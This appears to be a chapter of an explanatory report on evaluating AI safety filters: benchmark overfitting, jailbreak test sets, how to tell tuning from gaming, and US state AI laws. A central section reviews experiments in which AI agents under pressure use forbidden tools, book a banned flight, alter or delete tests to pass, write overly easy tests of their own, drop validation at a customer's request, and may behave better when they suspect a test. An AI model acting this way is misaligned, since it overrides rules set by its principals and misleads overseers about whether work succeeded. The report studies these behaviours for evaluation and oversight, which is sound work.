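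This is weak evidence that models had become used to the 2024 test's prompts, because the new prompts may just be harder. They are more realistic, and half of those in the evaluation begin with an appeal to authority. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, kept a perfect score on both sets because their companies' filters blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Their results therefore don't show whether the models themselves had become used to the old prompts.

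Training towards known tests can also make a model safer. In a 2026 experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI systems devise training methods to improve a model's results on several public safety benchmarks at once. The methods addressed ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. The best ones clearly reduced the failures they targeted, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the AI systems had not worked towards, to longer simulated conversations and to larger models. Because the researchers had kept some tests out of the process, they could distinguish this progress from a narrow trick that worked only on the benchmarks used for training.

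*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proposes a check that works even on an overused public test. Testers reword the requests without changing their meaning, add kinds of attack the developer has not seen, and report the results beside the original score. If a filter stops 98% of the known requests but only 70% of the reworded ones, much of its score comes from recognising particular phrases.

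A test stays useful longer when part of it is secret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) describes a safety test with more than 24,000 prompts in each language, divided into a public set for practice and a private set for the official result. Developers still learn a little about the private set each time they get an official score, but they learn much less from a single pass or fail than they would from a list of the prompts they missed.

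A small team can do something similar by splitting its secret requests into several sets and retiring each set after one use. With 2,000 requests, it could make five sets of 400. It would then have five fresh tests instead of one, but each would have more than twice the standard error of a test with all 2,000. A team that expects to need only one or two attempts is therefore better off with fewer, larger sets.

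New test sets also differ in difficulty, so the team should run the previous version of the filter on each new set. If the old version scored 95% last month and scores 97% on the new set, a new version that also scores 97% is no better, even though the monthly report would show a two-point gain.

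## AI agents that break rules or alter checks under pressure

AI agents can now do much of the work of tuning a filter, including writing code, running tests and adjusting settings. If a manager tells an agent to raise a filter's recall to 95% by Friday, the agent can improve the classifier or change the test. A manager who sees only the final score cannot tell which it did. An agent with access to a program's tests may delete a failing test instead of fixing the bug, as Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini point out in *ImpossibleBench* (2025).

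Several experiments suggest that deadlines affect how AI agents behave, even though agents have no career or bonus at stake. But the experiments provide stronger evidence about what agents do when their safe options fail than about the effect of deadlines.

### A safe tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 AI models in simulated jobs where they could do something dangerous. The dangers were cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, and AI systems that copy themselves or take over resources. In each job, the model had a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one dangerous. The instructions forbade the dangerous tool by name and described the harm it would cause. Both tools were stand-ins, so nothing dangerous happened.

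The safe tool always returns an error, with a note that the fault is in the system behind the tool, not in how the agent used it, so the agent can finish the task only by using the forbidden tool. After a first round without pressure, the agent receives up to 12 increasingly pressing messages, the later ones from more senior people. It can take up to 12 turns after each message. The next message arrives even if the agent says it is giving up. A run counts as a violation if the agent calls the forbidden tool at any point.

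Each run uses one of six kinds of pressure: a deadline, financial losses, scarce resources, threats to restrict or replace the agent, offers of greater influence, or weak oversight. The paper calls weak oversight "evaluation awareness", but uses the term to mean that nobody is likely to notice a violation, not that the agent recognises a test.

| Model | No pressure | All six pressures | Deadline pressure only | All six, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
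|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 12.6% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 15.9% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 16.9% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 20.1% | 48.5% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 28.7% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 53.1% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 67.3% | 83.7% |
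| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 67.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 68.6% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 80.2% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 81.8% | 84.3% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 46.4% | 64.2% |

All 12 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. Even among these 12, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rule more than seven times as often as o3 under the same pressure. General ability does not explain the difference, because a model's rank on Chatbot Arena barely correlated with its violation rate.

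The models understood the rule. When the researchers asked them whether they could use the forbidden tool, they said no in more than 99% of cases. But many seem to have relied on the tool's name to recognise the danger. When the researchers gave the tool a harmless-sounding name but kept the warning about its consequences, o4-mini's violation rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. An agent that would refuse to use a setting called "disable safety filter" might therefore use the same setting if an engineer had named it "fast mode".

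### How much of the rise comes from the deadline

The average violation rate rises from 18.6% without pressure to 46.9% with it, but the runs are not equally long. In the baseline, an agent has one round in which to break the rule. Under pressure, it has that round and up to 12 more. If a model has a probability $p$ of breaking the rule in each round, and the rounds are independent, the probability that it does so at least once in 13 rounds is

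$$1-(1-p)^{13}$$

For GPT-4o, with a baseline of 4.7%, the formula gives about 47%, almost exactly the rate the researchers measured under pressure. So in principle, the extra rounds alone could account for GPT-4o's whole increase. They cannot account for all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's, because the formula gives 39% and the measured rate was 78%. The formula also tends to overstate the effect of repetition because it treats the rounds as independent, whereas a model that avoids the forbidden tool in one round will probably avoid it again in the same scenario.

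Six of the 12 models, including GPT-4o, broke the rule more often in the first round with a pressure message than in the round before it, which is further evidence that the messages matter. But this message was the mildest of the 12, and a polite reminder that the task was unfinished might have had the same effect. Giving some agents 12 neutral reminders instead would show how much the pressure itself adds.

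Models broke the rule about as often under deadline pressure as under the other pressures. The average rate was 46.4% for deadlines, compared with a range from 42.8% for offers of influence to 49.0% for financial losses. Six models broke the rule more often under deadline pressure than their average across all six pressures, and the other six did so less often. Claude Sonnet 4 was one of the more sensitive models, with rates of 15.9% for deadlines and 7.2% for offers of influence. These figures do not isolate the effect of time pressure, because the deadline messages could also include the losses that a delay would cause, extra resources and closer monitoring.

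PropensityBench is therefore good evidence that many models will break a rule they know about if someone keeps asking them to finish a blocked task, but weak evidence that deadlines lead to more rule-breaking than other reasons to finish.

### Rules that make the task impossible

In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) gave AI agents goals that conflicted with their rules. They adapted three existing agent tests, covering travel planning, websites and software tools, and added a medical scenario. In one travel task, an agent had to get someone to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using a plane. It found that the fastest train would arrive five hours late, checked the alternatives and decided to book a flight "as an exception". It should have explained that no permitted route would arrive in time, as it did when the request did not stress urgency.

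The researchers measured safety adherence as the share of applicable rules that an agent obeyed at each step, averaged over all steps. An agent that takes ten steps, with five rules applying to each, and breaks one rule once scores 0.98. A single serious violation, such as the one flight in a long search for trains, can therefore look trivial.

Adherence fell for all five models. GPT-4o's score dropped from 0.711 under low pressure to 0.545 under high pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's dropped from 0.692 to 0.468. Llama 3 70B's score dropped less, from 0.431 to 0.397. Some of the decline may have come from the tasks rather than the urgency, since the high-pressure tasks were designed to make the rules harder to obey.

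Jiang and Tang conclude that better reasoning makes the problem worse, because capable models use it to justify breaking the rules. Their results give this only limited support. GPT-4o lost 23% of its initial score, while Qwen3-8B, the smallest model tested, lost 24%. They measured rationalisation by having GPT-4o grade every model's reasoning, including its own, and they acknowledge that a model may be a biased judge. PropensityBench also found almost no relationship between ability and violations.

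They tested several remedies. One repeated the safety rules prominently in the instructions, and another had the agent criticise its plan before acting. A third, pressure isolation, keeps urgent messages and failed attempts away from the part of the system that makes the plan. The table shows adherence under high pressure, where 1 means the agent obeyed every rule.

| Remedy | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3-32B |
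|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.545 | 0.468 | 0.328 |
| Repeated safety rules | 0.511 | Not reported | 0.409 |
| Self-criticism | 0.529 | Not reported | 0.334 |
| Pressure isolation | 0.561 | 0.558 | 0.354 |

No remedy worked well for every model. Repeating the rules helped Qwen3-32B but not GPT-4o, and self-criticism made little difference for either. Isolation clearly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but barely helped GPT-4o.

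The researchers compare only the size of each decline, which makes isolation look more effective. With isolation, Qwen3-32B's score fell by 0.047 between low and high pressure, compared with 0.130 without it. About two-thirds of this improvement came from a worse score under low pressure, which left less room for a decline.

### A formula for giving in

*Agentic Pressure* (Jiang, Luo and Tang, 2026) reports the same results as the earlier paper, to the third decimal place, for every model and remedy, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

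The later paper adds a formula for when an agent will break a rule. It defines pressure, $P$, as a quantity that grows with the work still to do and with the user's urgency, and shrinks with the time or other resources left. The agent is supposed to choose the action with the lowest total of two costs. One is the pressure multiplied by the chance that the action will fail to achieve the goal. The other is a fixed penalty, $\lambda$, which applies only if the action breaks a rule. If obeying fails with probability $f_o$ and breaking the rule fails with probability $f_b$, the agent breaks the rule when

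$$P f_o > P f_b + \lambda, \quad\text{or}\quad P\,(f_o - f_b) > \lambda$$

The paper gives the condition as $P > \lambda$, which follows when obeying is certain to fail and breaking the rule is certain to work, as in the Tokyo task. The researchers say the formulas describe overall behaviour and are not for calculating actual values, so the condition is a way of thinking about the problem rather than a tested law.

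They infer that raising the penalty is futile, because the pressure keeps growing as the remaining time approaches zero. The formula also suggests writing the agent's instructions so that a clear explanation that the task is impossible counts as a success. Obeying the rules then no longer means failing, so $f_o$ is close to zero and the agent gains nothing by breaking the rule, however high the pressure. For example, a manager could tell an agent to "reach 95% recall, or tell me by Friday why you can't."

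### Tests that only a cheat can pass

A passing score normally does not show how the agent got it. Zhong and colleagues solved this problem by making coding tasks impossible. They changed tasks from two existing collections, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, so that the tests contradicted the written specification.

Suppose a specification requires a shop to charge for shipping on orders under $50, but the altered test passes only if shipping is free on a $30 order. A program that follows the specification fails the test. An agent can pass only by ignoring the specification or interfering with the test, so its pass rate on such tasks is its cheating rate.

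Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated in ways that ranged from simply changing the tests to much more elaborate tricks. The cheating rate depended on the wording of the instructions, the agent's access to the tests and the feedback it received between attempts. A team that uses agents controls all three. For example, if an agent doesn't need to edit the tests, the team can make them read-only for the agent.

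A pass on an impossible task shows that the agent violated the specification, but not why. The agent may have assumed, as a human programmer might, that the test was a more recent statement of what the customer wanted. That wouldn't excuse failing to mention the contradiction, but it differs from knowingly faking a result.

The same method could work for a safety filter. A team could add ten plainly harmless requests to a test set and mislabel them as harmful. A good filter should let these ten through, even though the test will count them as errors. If the agent's filter blocks them but lets similar requests through, the agent has probably fitted it to the labels.

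Cheating can greatly distort a measurement. Suppose an agent honestly solves a share $s$ of its tasks and successfully cheats on a share $c$ of the rest. If the tester counts every pass, the measured success rate is

$$s + (1-s)\,c$$

With $s$ at 60% and $c$ at 25%, the agent appears to succeed 70% of the time. Cheating distorts the result much more when the tester is estimating how long a task the agent can handle. A common measure is the task length, in human working time, at which the agent succeeds half the time. If the agent cheats successfully on 40% of the tasks it can't solve, its measured success rate reaches 50% at the length where it honestly solves only one task in six. If it cheats successfully on half of them, the measured rate never falls below 50%, so the estimate has no upper limit. Two testers with the same records could publish very different estimates depending on whether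 they count cheating as success or failure.

Jiang and Tang's results show a smaller effect of this kind. They counted a task as successful if the agent reached the goal, even by breaking rules, or gave a good explanation of why the goal was impossible. On this measure, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 0.609 to 0.690 under high pressure, while its adherence to the rules fell. A company that tracked only this success rate would have concluded that pressure improved the agent.

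### Agents that write their own tests

An agent can also get a misleading result from a test it wrote itself. In *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), seven AI models built AI agents for simulated businesses, for tasks such as checking invoices or handling airline bookings. Each model interviewed a simulated customer, built the agent, wrote tests for it and used the results to improve it. The researchers then tested the finished agent on data that the model had never seen.

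The builders' own tests were usually too easy. In 86 of 132 builds, or 65%, the agent reached a score of at least 99% on them, and in 26 builds it did so at the first attempt. Claude Opus 5 reached that level in 15 of its 21 builds, but its agents averaged only 44.7% on the researchers' tests. (This average uses the lowest score from three builds for each test case, so it is a strict standard.)

The researchers also checked whether improvement on the builder's tests carried over to their own tests. In 13 builds by Claude Opus 4.8, the score on the builder's tests rose by an average of 16.9 points, and the score on the researchers' tests rose by 3.2. The builder's tests were still somewhat informative, because when both scores changed, they moved in the same direction 10 times out of 11. But in six of the 24 attempted improvements, the builder's score rose and the researchers' score did not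 change.

This can happen without cheating. Half of the builders' test sets had no more than seven or eight cases, and an agent that passes eight randomly chosen cases could still have a true failure rate as high as 31%. The builders also missed many of the customer's requirements, so they couldn't test for them. The best model uncovered 65% of the requirements, compared with 83% for human participants.

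Lack of time does not explain the small test sets either. Builders had up to three hours, but Opus 4.8 typically finished in about 13 minutes. An agent can test too little even when no deadline is near, so more time may not help unless the instructions also specify how much testing is enough.

In a separate experiment, Srivastava and colleagues scripted the simulated customer to be difficult in ordinary ways. It was impatient, questioned decisions without giving reasons or asked the builder to cut a corner. The agents mostly stood firm when the customer openly disputed what they said, but they gave in every time it pressed them to drop validation, the checks that the product works. Their resistance depended on how visible a failure would be rather than how serious it was.

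"Every time" probably means only a few times, because the researchers could score only 24 cases across six kinds of pressure. If agents gave way four times out of four, the true rate could still be as low as about 47%. Even so, the agents did badly with customers who wanted to skip the tests, and such customers are much more common than ones who want a biological weapon.

### From simulated pressure to real work

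The rates in these experiments are not predictions of how often agents will break rules at work. In PropensityBench, the safe tool never recovers, and an agent that writes to the simulated organisation gets only an acknowledgement. An engineer's agent can often wait an hour and try again, or ask someone for help. But it may also face pressures the researchers did not think of, and may keep working for days.

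To estimate how often its agents break rules in real use, a company also has to know how often they run out of safe options. Suppose agents carry out 100,000 tasks a day, run out of safe options in 1% of them, and break a rule in 12% of those cases. That makes 120 violations a day. If they run out of safe options in only one task in 10,000, there is about one violation a day. The experiments help estimate the 12%, but a company can learn how often its agents run out of safe options only from records of their work.

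Jiang and Tang consider their results a lower bound, because real money or equipment would put more pressure on an agent than a simulated emergency does. That is possible, but higher stakes could equally make an agent more careful. A model might also break a rule because it detects that the emergency is simulated and nobody can get hurt.

Many of the models studied by Nayan and colleagues could recognise a test. A model that does so may follow the rules more strictly than it would at work, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner in the laboratory than on the road. A forbidden tool with an alarming name is a fairly obvious sign of a test, so the higher violation rates with harmless-sounding names could mean that models rely on words to spot danger, that they behave better when they suspect a test, or both. Either way, the rates with harmless-sounding names are probably the better guide to real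 work, where few tools have alarming names.

A developer can check a simulation against what agents do in ordinary use. It could sample real tasks in which an agent's safe method failed, have people review what the agent did next, and see whether models that break more rules in the simulation also break more in real tasks. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes went ahead without asking permission in internal tests, which suggests that the problem did not end with the 2025 models, but the company published no rates to compare with those from the simulations.

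Companies can limit what an agent is able to do before they know precisely how often agents break rules. An agent that works on a filter needs to run the tests, but it rarely needs permission to edit them or to change the release threshold. If it thinks a threshold is wrong, it can propose a new one, with evidence, to the person who approves such changes. Test cases that the agent never sees can also show whether its improvements are real. These limits work the same way whether the agent breaks rules in 2% of difficult cases or 80%, and however it responds to a deadline.

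## Telling legitimate tuning from gaming

A reviewer usually sees an old setting, a new setting and an explanation from the people who wanted the change. Suppose an AI team raises its filter's blocking threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 a week before launch. The reviewer can't observe the team's motives, but she can ask questions that teams tend to answer differently depending on whether they were tuning the filter or gaming the test.

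How much she learns from an answer depends on how much more often it comes up with gaming than with tuning. Suppose that 90% of gamed changes follow a failing result, but so do 50% of legitimate ones. (These figures are invented.) If she began by thinking that gaming and tuning were equally likely, finding out that the team had just failed a test raises the probability of gaming to

$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.5} \approx 64\%$$

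Now suppose that 80% of gamed changes come without new evidence about the hazard, compared with 10% of legitimate ones. Finding no new evidence would by itself raise the probability of gaming to 89%, so she should spend more time asking about evidence than about dates. She also shouldn't treat each bad answer as independent evidence, because a team in a hurry tends to skip several steps at once.

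### What to ask about a change

A reviewer can still start by checking whether the change came before or after the failing result, since a team can't pick a limit to fit a result it hasn't seen. But the official test may be the wrong event to check against, because engineers often know from a practice run that they will probably fail. The reviewer should find out when anyone on the team first expected a failure and when someone first proposed the change.

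Outsiders can seldom find out both when a developer changed a threshold and when it got the relevant test results. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on May 26, 2026, two weeks before it launched Claude Fable 5. In its public log, Anthropic gives the date and explains that the new threshold is meant to track the threat better, but outsiders can't tell from the log which test results the company already had.

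The next question is whether there is new evidence about the hazard or only about the failure to pass. "We catch 90% and the limit is 95%" describes the product's score and gives no reason to think 90% is safe. It helps to ask whether the evidence would mean the same thing if the product had passed. A test of whether hydrogen ignites would mean the same thing either way, but a complaint that the limit is delaying the launch would not.

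If the team presents only one error rate, the reviewer should ask for the other and check that both come from fresh data. Someone gaming a filter improves the error rate that is blocking the launch and doesn't want to measure how much the other got worse. In the example, the team might report that the filter now stops 0.7% of harmless requests instead of 1.2%, but omit that recall fell from 95% to 91%. A team that was tuning the filter would have needed both figures to make its decision, so it should have them ready.

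A reviewer can also ask whether the same kind of evidence would have led the team to tighten the filter. Suppose the team raises the blocking threshold from 0.30 to 0.40 after chemists read 60 requests that scored in that range and found that only three would have helped an attacker. If nobody read the requests that scored between 0.20 and 0.30, the study could have justified loosening the filter or leaving it alone, but never tightening it. The reviewer can see this from the study's design without knowing what anyone intended.

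The history of earlier changes also helps distinguish tuning from gaming. If every change loosened the safeguards, that would be a warning sign, though a weak one if the team had started with a very wide safety margin. Anthropic's log includes changes in both directions. In March 2025, the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes, and six weeks later it narrowed its security standard.

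The reviewer needs to know by name who approved the change, not just that a safety committee exists, because people who will miss a target if the launch slips have a reason to accept thin evidence. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework has an advisory group that reviews risks but lets the company's leaders decide without it, although the board can reverse their decisions. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three councils that might review its decisions, while the version that replaced it mentions only an "appropriate governance function".

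Disclosure is another sign, because a team that games a test usually needs to hide it from the people who rely on the result, whereas a team that is tuning has less to lose by telling them. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had replaced the tasks its policy specified for testing how well models work on their own, although one reading of the policy required an update first. The company thought the new tasks gave better evidence, and readers could at least consider that claim. But disclosure doesn't settle the matter. Qwen3Guard's developers disclosed how they had calculated their flattering average, but no user could get that average.

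Finally, investigators can compare results in use with results in the test. If a change improved only the score, a gap between the two should eventually appear. If a filter catches 95% of harmful requests in the test but only 80% of those that investigators later find in real traffic, something is wrong with the test, even if nobody intended it. This comparison comes too late to stop the launch, and it may take years when harm is rare.

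### The questions applied to five cases

In the table, "unknown" marks what the published accounts leave open.

| Question | Artemis hydrogen limit | Fable 5 biology filter, August 2026 | Uber's braking delay | Anthropic's security standard, May 2025 | Daihatsu's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before or after a failing result? | After the 2022 leaks | After launch; no failed test reported | After false alarms | Unknown | Often altered to avoid failing |
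| New evidence about the hazard? | Yes, ignition tests | Expert advice, but no published data | Only about false alarms | None cited | None |
| Both error rates on fresh data? | Unknown | Diversions fell by 85%; misses unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Would the evidence have tightened the limit? | Possibly, if hydrogen had ignited at a low concentration | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No, as there was none |
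| Who approved it? | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The board approves policy changes | Nobody entitled to |
| Was it disclosed? | Yes | Yes | By investigators, after the crash | Yes, in the public log | Not until 2023 |
| Do results in use match? | No reported ignition, which proves little | Unknown | No | Unknown | Mostly, by later checks |

NASA's change to the hydrogen limit looks most like tuning. It came after the rocket had repeatedly failed to meet the old limit, but NASA could point to tests of whether the gas would burn, which is the danger the limit was meant to prevent. The most useful missing figure is the concentration at which the gas began to ignite.

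The Fable 5 change could also be legitimate tuning. Nobody has reported that the filter was failing a release test, and Anthropic had tightened its cybersecurity filter a month earlier, so it wasn't only loosening its filters. But that judgment depends on the recall of the old and new filters, which is unpublished.

Uber's one-second delay is harder to classify than the crash suggests. Uber had good reason to want fewer false alarms, but no published account shows that it measured what the delay would do in a real emergency, and the NTSB found its risk assessment inadequate. Even if Uber meant the change as tuning, it had the effect of gaming because it reduced false alarms without anyone showing that the cars were safer overall.

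Anthropic supported its 2025 change with an argument about which attackers mattered and cited no new discovery. According to Stelling and colleagues, its board must approve changes to the policy, but that requirement doesn't show what the board knew about the company's readiness for the old standard. A security standard has no exact equivalent of a filter's error rates, but the nearest would be the number of employees the new wording excluded.

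The answers for Daihatsu are mostly clear because an outside committee searched the company's files. The case also shows that good results in use don't prove that a suspicious change was legitimate. Nearly all the cars turned out to meet the legal standards, so a reviewer who had looked only at accidents would have found nothing.

### Results crowded just inside a limit

A reviewer who has many results can compare the number of filters that barely passed with the number that barely failed. Suppose a company requires 95% recall and tests each filter on 400 harmful requests, so a filter must catch at least 380 to pass. The reviewer counts the filters that caught 376 to 379 and those that caught 380 to 383. A few lucky or unlucky requests decide whether a filter this close to the limit passes, so it should be about equally likely to fall in either group.

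She finds 20 results in this range, and 17 of them are passes. If each side is equally likely and the results are independent, the probability of 17 or more passes is

$$\frac{\binom{20}{17}+\binom{20}{18}+\binom{20}{19}+\binom{20}{20}}{2^{20}} = \frac{1{,}351}{1{,}048{,}576} \approx 0.13\%$$

Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation is easy to misuse. She has to choose the range before looking at the results, with the same number of possible scores on each side of the limit. If most of the company's filters are comfortably above the limit, passes will also be somewhat more common within the range. With a 60% chance of a pass each time, the probability of 17 or more passes rises to about 1.6%. Checking many companies also makes her more likely to find the pattern by chance. If she checks 50 honest companies, there is about a 6% chance that at least one will have a result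 this lopsided.

Honest rework can produce the same pattern. Suppose ten of the 20 filters were originally just below the limit and ten were just above it. Engineers retrain the ten that failed. Seven of them then catch a few more requests and pass, and the engineers stop working on those seven because they now meet the requirement. If the company keeps only the latest results, its records show 17 narrow passes and three near misses. The records would look the same if someone had deleted difficult requests from the test until those seven filters passed.

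To tell these apart, the reviewer needs the first results as well as the last, and a record of what changed in between. She can then test the seven filters on new requests. Suppose their true recall is 95.4% if the retraining worked, but still 94.4% if someone only edited the test. Each filter would have about a 70% chance of passing a new 400-request test in the first case and about a 35% chance in the second. On average, about five of the seven would pass in the first case and two or three in the second, a difference too small to rely on.

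The average recall across the seven filters is more informative. If each filter gets its own 400 new requests, the seven tests together contain 2,800, and the standard error of the average is only about 0.4 points, so a one-point difference will usually be visible. The reviewer can then reach a conclusion about the group, although she may still be unable to say which filter was at fault.

A lack of crowding doesn't show that a company tuned its filter legitimately either, because a filter patched to fit the test set can score 400 out of 400, far from the range she is checking.

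### Late changes and bad motives

A late change to a limit should prompt further questions, but its date alone doesn't show that the team gamed the test. Testing often produces the evidence for such a change. A team may discover only from a failed test that its limit rests on a wrong assumption, and a rule against changing limits after a failure would force it to keep the mistake.

But a failure also affects where people look for evidence. Suppose a filter fails because it stops too many harmless requests, and the team spends a week searching its rules for one that is too strict. It will probably find one, because any long set of rules contains a few mistakes. The evidence against that rule may be sound. But the team might also have found a rule that was too lax if it had spent the week looking for one, and nobody looked because a lax rule wasn't delaying the launch.

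A reviewer can correct for this by having someone check a random sample of the rules for mistakes in either direction. She can also approve the new limit for future products while holding the current one to the old limit. The second option removes most of the temptation, but it delays the product needlessly if the old limit was wrong, so it makes most sense when the evidence is doubtful or the possible harm is severe.

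Another objection is that a change made from a bad motive can still be correct. If the old limit protected nobody, restoring it to punish the manager who relaxed it would help no one, so the reviewer should leave the new limit in place and deal with the manager's conduct separately.

A team's motive still matters when the reviewer has to rely on evidence the team selected. If a looser limit is unsafe, and each study has a 5% chance of wrongly finding it safe, then five independent studies have a 23% chance of producing at least one that does. The team could show the reviewer only that study without telling her anything false, so she needs to ask for all five.

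Being right once is also a poor reason to trust the procedure. If a manager who skips the evidence is still right 70% of the time, the chance that ten such changes are all correct is less than 3%.

### What outsiders can inspect

Most outsiders cannot question the team, so they depend on what a developer publishes. They can compare versions of a document to see what changed. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI committed in February 2025 to having outside red teams test its safeguards, and that it had removed this commitment by August. Google DeepMind had described one threshold as a substantial acceleration of AI progress, such as a doubling of the rate from 2020 to 2024. The next version of its document dropped the example and the dates. Neither company clearly justified these changes, so readers couldn't tell whether the companies had learned something or lowered their standards.

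The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires an explanation for some changes of this kind. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. If a company makes a "material modification" to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

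The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification". A company that regards a change as minor, as Anthropic did in May 2025, might therefore conclude that it owes no justification. Because the law allows 30 days to publish a justification, a company that changed its framework eight days before releasing a model could publish its reasons 22 days after the release. (Anthropic published its change immediately, before the law existed.) The law also doesn't specify that the justification must include evidence about the hazard.

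The rule covers the framework, so it probably doesn't require a developer to justify retraining a filter unless the framework itself changes. When a large developer launches a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. Those summaries could include error rates, but the law doesn't explicitly require them to.

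California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework or making materially false statements about following it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than a day, so the fine alone is unlikely to outweigh the cost of a delayed launch, and public embarrassment may matter more.

Employees can often tell outsiders things that aren't in the documents, such as whether someone proposed a looser limit the morning after a failed test. The California law protects staff responsible for handling safety incidents if they report a violation or a substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It does not protect every complaint about a threshold, and a company that has openly loosened its framework may not have broken any rule.

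The law gives outsiders less help in checking results after deployment. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but these are mostly events that involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A filter that lets through hundreds of dangerous requests without any known injury might never lead to a report. The public will see only anonymised summaries, the first due in 2027.

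New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text on the New York State Senate's site requires large developers to write, follow and publish a framework, in nearly the same words as California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that developers must again publish a justification for material changes within 30 days. The act shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and raises the maximum fine for repeat violations to $3 million, but it has no whistleblower protections.

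New York will also have a dedicated office that can demand additional reports. The office could, for example, require developers to report both error rates whenever they loosen a filter, though the act does not oblige it to do so.

Illinois went further by requiring audits in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later. California's bill originally required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to address opposition, according to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly.

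From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and any other material they reasonably need, although the developer can require them to read it on the premises or take no copies. The audit report must describe material departures from the requirements and assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. The developer then publishes the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

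Such an audit could help show who approved a change and whether that person could have refused it. But the auditor checks compliance, so a developer that openly lowers a threshold, justifies the change and follows the new version could pass. Anthropic's policy, in the version that Stelling and colleagues scored, similarly limited its outside reviews to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An annual audit may also happen many months after the launch that prompted a change.

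The state laws may not last in their current form. In April 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* described President Trump's executive order directing federal agencies to challenge burdensome state AI laws. The firm thought the New York and California laws could be prime targets. California's law already includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

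In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. According to Stelling and colleagues, signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria. The code also asks them to keep a changelog explaining how and why the framework has changed. A regulator can therefore compare the versions and the reasons for each change, even if the public sees less, though it relies on the company for those reasons.

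Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in 2026 to embed outside evaluators, who could see more than any of these documents show. An evaluator who is there when a model fails a test can record the result before anyone proposes a new limit. Evaluators could also run the old and new versions of a filter on their own requests, and perhaps compare the results with how the filter behaves in use.

How much of this they can do depends on what they can access. Evaluators with access to a model but not to internal discussions may see that a threshold moved without learning why. thezvi's criticism that neither company had given evaluators everything an employee could see therefore matters. The public also learns nothing unless the evaluators can publish what they find, including findings the company dislikes. And because the arrangement is voluntary, a company could end it without breaking these laws.

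| Measure | Status | Questions it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Was the change disclosed? What evidence did the company give? |
| EU code of practice | Published in July 2025; developers choose whether to sign | The same two questions, mainly for the regulator |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The same two; others if the new office asks for more data |
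| Illinois's audits | From January 2028 | Who approved the change? Did the company disclose it as required? |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary pledges from 2026 | Did a failing result come first? Do both error rates hold up on fresh data and in use? |

None of these measures directly shows whether a company would have tightened its limit on the same kind of evidence. Outsiders can get a partial answer by collecting the changes a company published over several years and counting how many loosened limits and how many tightened them. If limits were equally likely to be too strict or too lax, the chance of ten changes in a row all loosening them would be about 0.1%. Developers that deliberately start with strict limits, as Anthropic says it did with Fable 5, will more often have good reasons to loosen them, so the count is most useful for comparing companies that started with similarly strict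 limits.
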